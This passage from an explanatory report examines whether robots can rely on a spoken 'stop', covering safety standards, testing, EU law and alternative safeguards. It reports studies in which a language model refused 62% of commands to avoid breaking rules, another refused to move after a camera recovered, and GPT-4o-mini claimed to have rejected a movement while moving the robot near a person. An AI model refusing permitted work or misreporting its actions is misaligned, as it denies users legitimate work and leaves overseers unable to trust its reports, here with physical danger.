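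IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, does measure failures per attempt for functions that people need no more than once a year. Its lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows a failure probability between 1% and 10%. The observed 6% would fit, although the test was so small that the true rate could be almost 15%. To claim a SIL, the manufacturer also has to show that the hardware tolerates or detects faults and that the software was developed under strict controls.

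The hourly failure rates mainly describe components that break at random, such as a relay that sticks, but a recogniser can miss a word when every component is working. It may also miss one person's voice almost every time, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

A performance level (PL) describes only the control system, from its input to its output. For a spoken stop, the input is the sound at the microphone. A system with PL d would not protect someone who did not notice the danger and so said nothing.

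### What a speech recogniser would have to prove

Engineers calculate these hourly rates from data on the components, the redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects by itself, because measuring the rates directly would take too long. To show a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about a million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take 114 years with one robot running continuously, or almost 14 months with a hundred. Engineers can calculate a rate for the microphone, computer and wiring of a spoken stop, but there are no comparable data on how a neural network mishears people.

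The recogniser would therefore need separate evidence from tests. The manufacturer would first have to define which words and languages the recogniser handles, how far away the speaker may be, how loud the surroundings may get, and whether it works for children, people with strong accents and people who are shouting. The tests would then have to cover difficult combinations of these conditions, such as a frightened person shouting from behind the robot while a vacuum cleaner is running.

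The number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings. Suppose that a manufacturer records 30 people saying "stop" 100 times each. With a correlation of 0.1 between recordings of the same person, the formula for grouped measurements given by Yang and colleagues reduces the 3,000 recordings to

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent ones. Even without a single miss, that is slightly too few to show a miss rate below 1%. Three thousand different people saying the word once each would be enough to show a rate below 0.1%.

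The equipment would also have to detect its own faults. A loudspeaker on the robot could play a short test sound every few seconds, and the robot would stop if the microphone did not pick it up. This test would reveal a broken or covered microphone, but not a recogniser that works poorly with a particular accent. The Sick contributors describe similar rules for wireless emergency stops, which require the system to monitor the connection, warn the operator when the signal weakens and stop the machine if the connection is lost for too long.

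This evidence applies to one version of the software, so a manufacturer who updates the recogniser has to repeat at least some of the tests. This practically rules out a cloud service whose provider can change the model without notice.

### Stops that nobody asked for

A recogniser can also detect "stop" when nobody has told the robot to stop. The word is common in conversation, on the radio and in instructions to children and dogs. If a keyword spotter stopped a robot by mistake once every 40 hours, and someone needed the stop once every 1,000 hours, there would be 25 false stops for every real one. People would probably get used to restarting the robot without looking, or switch the voice stop off.

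Emergency stop buttons on construction machinery may have a protective collar to prevent accidental presses. The European Commission accepts such collars only if they do not make the button harder to reach, and in principle it rejects a collar that encloses the button completely unless tests show that it is suitable. Raising the detection threshold of a keyword spotter similarly prevents false stops, but people then have to speak more clearly to stop the robot. By the Commission's reasoning, the threshold should stay low enough that a frightened person can still do so.

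False stops can cause injuries as well as lost time. A humanoid that stops mid-stride may fall on someone, and an arm that jerks to a halt may spill hot soup. ISO requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional hazards, and nobody should have to think about its consequences before using it. A robot that is safe only if people call "stop" at the right moment does not meet that requirement.

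Tests should therefore count false stops and unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous failures, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score on a test that counted only violations. In a simulation by Bajrami and colleagues, the language model qwen3:30b never broke a safety rule, but it achieved this by refusing 62% of commands. After a disconnected camera was working again, GPT-4o-mini sometimes acted as if it were still off and refused to move for up to eight commands.

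### European law

EU law takes much the same position as ISO 13850. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires most machines to have emergency stop devices with clearly visible, identifiable and quickly accessible controls. The devices must work at all times and must back up other safeguards rather than replace them. A spoken command has no visible control. A sign showing the stop word would help, but a visitor would still have to read it before the emergency.

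A spoken stop does not qualify as a protective device under the Regulation either. Such a device must prevent people from reaching moving parts, and if one of its components fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. A keyword spotter that constantly confirms that it is working could meet the second requirement, but a microphone cannot prevent people from reaching moving parts. The Regulation also directs designers to avoid work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring, and a robot that is safe only while someone watches it creates such work.

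Where relevant, the Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and to communicate what they are going to do and why. This could help with a spoken stop, because a person who knows the robot's next movement can call a stop sooner, but it does not make speech an acceptable emergency control.

The Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Older texts give the date as 14 January, which was later corrected, according to a comparison by IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy. IBF Solutions also says that the new European version of ISO 13855 was prepared as a harmonised standard only for the old Directive. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can normally presume that their machine meets the corresponding legal requirements, so they should check whether this version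 is also harmonised under the Regulation.

A spoken stop that relies on machine learning may need an independent assessment if the manufacturer sells it as a safety function. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by a law firm, says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, which is an organisation authorised by governments to test products. However, the legal category the article describes covers only safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which may not include a keyword spotter whose neural network no longer changes after training.

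The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the technical requirements for AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap because manufacturers of AI safety components have no AI-specific legal duties in the meantime. The general safety requirements still apply, as EUROGIP points out, and they are already demanding for a spoken stop.

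Most of the prototypes in the published tests are probably exempt from the Regulation, which does not cover machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. The exemption ends when a company turns such a prototype into a product. Some household appliances are also exempt because they come under the rules for electrical goods, so a manufacturer of home robots has to check which law applies.

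### Robots in homes and public places

The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1, is little help with the robots people are most likely to talk to. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it excludes household consumer products, service robots that deal with the public, and medical and healthcare robots.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, wearable robots that assist movement, and robots that carry people. It does not cover medical devices, so it may exclude a wheelchair-mounted arm. It deals with hazards from a robot's wrong decisions and from people who are unaware that a robot is nearby. A spoken stop can interrupt a wrong decision if someone notices it, but it does not protect a person who has not seen the robot. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally, so designers should check which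 edition is in force.

### Should robots have a spoken stop at all?

Sangchai and colleagues are the most confident supporters of voice, concluding that their speech system provides "reliable safety handling". Letting the word "STOP" bypass the language model is an advantage, but a test in which three people each said the word once is too small to show that others can depend on it.

Bajrami and colleagues want deterministic monitors on the robot, which always give the same output for the same input, to enforce every time-critical limit. They argue that language models are too slow for this, with even the fastest an order of magnitude slower than the half second they allow for one safety rule. That is roughly true of the cloud models, but the local model took only about two and a half times as long as the rule allows. Their stronger argument is that the models' replies can be wrong about the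 robot's actions. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a movement while it was moving the robot at 50% speed with a person 0.6 m away.

These objections apply to language models, not to voice commands in general. A keyword spotter is much faster than a language model and makes no decisions about the task. It also fills a gap in the proposal by Bajrami and colleagues, which relies on the language model to handle dangers such as a knife handed over blade-first. That danger can be urgent too, and if the person sees the blade coming and says "stop", a keyword spotter can stop the arm before the language model has finished responding.

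Deterministic monitors also make mistakes when their sensor readings are wrong. In 3 of the 61 rule violations by the cloud models, the measured distance was acceptable but the true distance was too short. A simple monitor using the same reading would also have allowed those movements. The ISO formulas include position allowances for this reason.

A third position is that voice can supplement a required emergency stop. Luiz Shida of IDEC, a switch manufacturer, argues in Control Design that a remote control or touch panel may not replace the required stop but may be an additional way to trigger it. He does not discuss voice, but his reasoning easily extends to it. A keyword spotter could trigger the same stop circuit as the red button, and the robot would then stay still until someone reset it by hand. This would help people who are carrying a heavy box or have a sleeve caught, as well as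 the wheelchair users for whom Xiao and Cossovich designed their arm.

This position fits the rules and the evidence best, provided designers give the spoken stop no credit when they assess the risk. If they remove a light curtain or let the robot move faster because people can shout, they are using the spoken stop as a substitute for a safeguard. Users may make the same mistake by standing closer to a robot that has always stopped on command.

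### What the alternatives protect against

| Measure | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken stop | dangers that someone recognises, even with both hands full | unnoticed or very fast dangers, noise, people who cannot speak |
| Automatic monitoring | people coming too close, even if they notice nothing | wrong actions at a permitted distance, dangers the sensors cannot detect |
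| Worn stop button | dangers that the wearer recognises, even in noise | unnoticed dangers, wearers without a free hand |
| Low speed and force | serious injury from many collisions, even if nobody reacts | blades, hot liquids, a heavy robot falling over |

Only automatic monitoring or keeping the robot's speed and force low can protect people who have not noticed the danger, so at least one of them has to provide the basic protection. Monitoring works well where people and robots can stay apart. It is less useful when a robot has to hand something over, because stopping the robot whenever a person is near also prevents the handover.

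A worn stop button does much the same job as a spoken stop and usually does it better. It is faster for someone who already has a finger on it, other people's conversation cannot trigger it, and an engineer can calculate its failure rate from its components. However, people have to remember to wear it, and visitors will not have one. The two complement each other, because a bystander without a button can still shout, and a worker can press the button when the workshop is too noisy for voice commands.

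Low speed and force make a collision less harmful but do not prevent it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1 puts a robot in Class I, which needs only PL b, if its arm weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 N (about the weight of 5 kg) and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. At 250 mm/s, an arm with a keyword spotter still travels about 0.35 m after a wrong movement begins before it stops. A spoken stop may therefore come too late for a person closer than that, who has to be protected by the low force.

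Automatic monitoring cannot keep the wheelchair-mounted arm, for example, away from its user, because its job may be to bring a cup to the user's mouth. Its speed and force must be low enough to make an ordinary bump harmless, and a caregiver can carry a stop button. The spoken stop then lets the user halt a movement that is within every force limit but is bringing a fork towards an eye.
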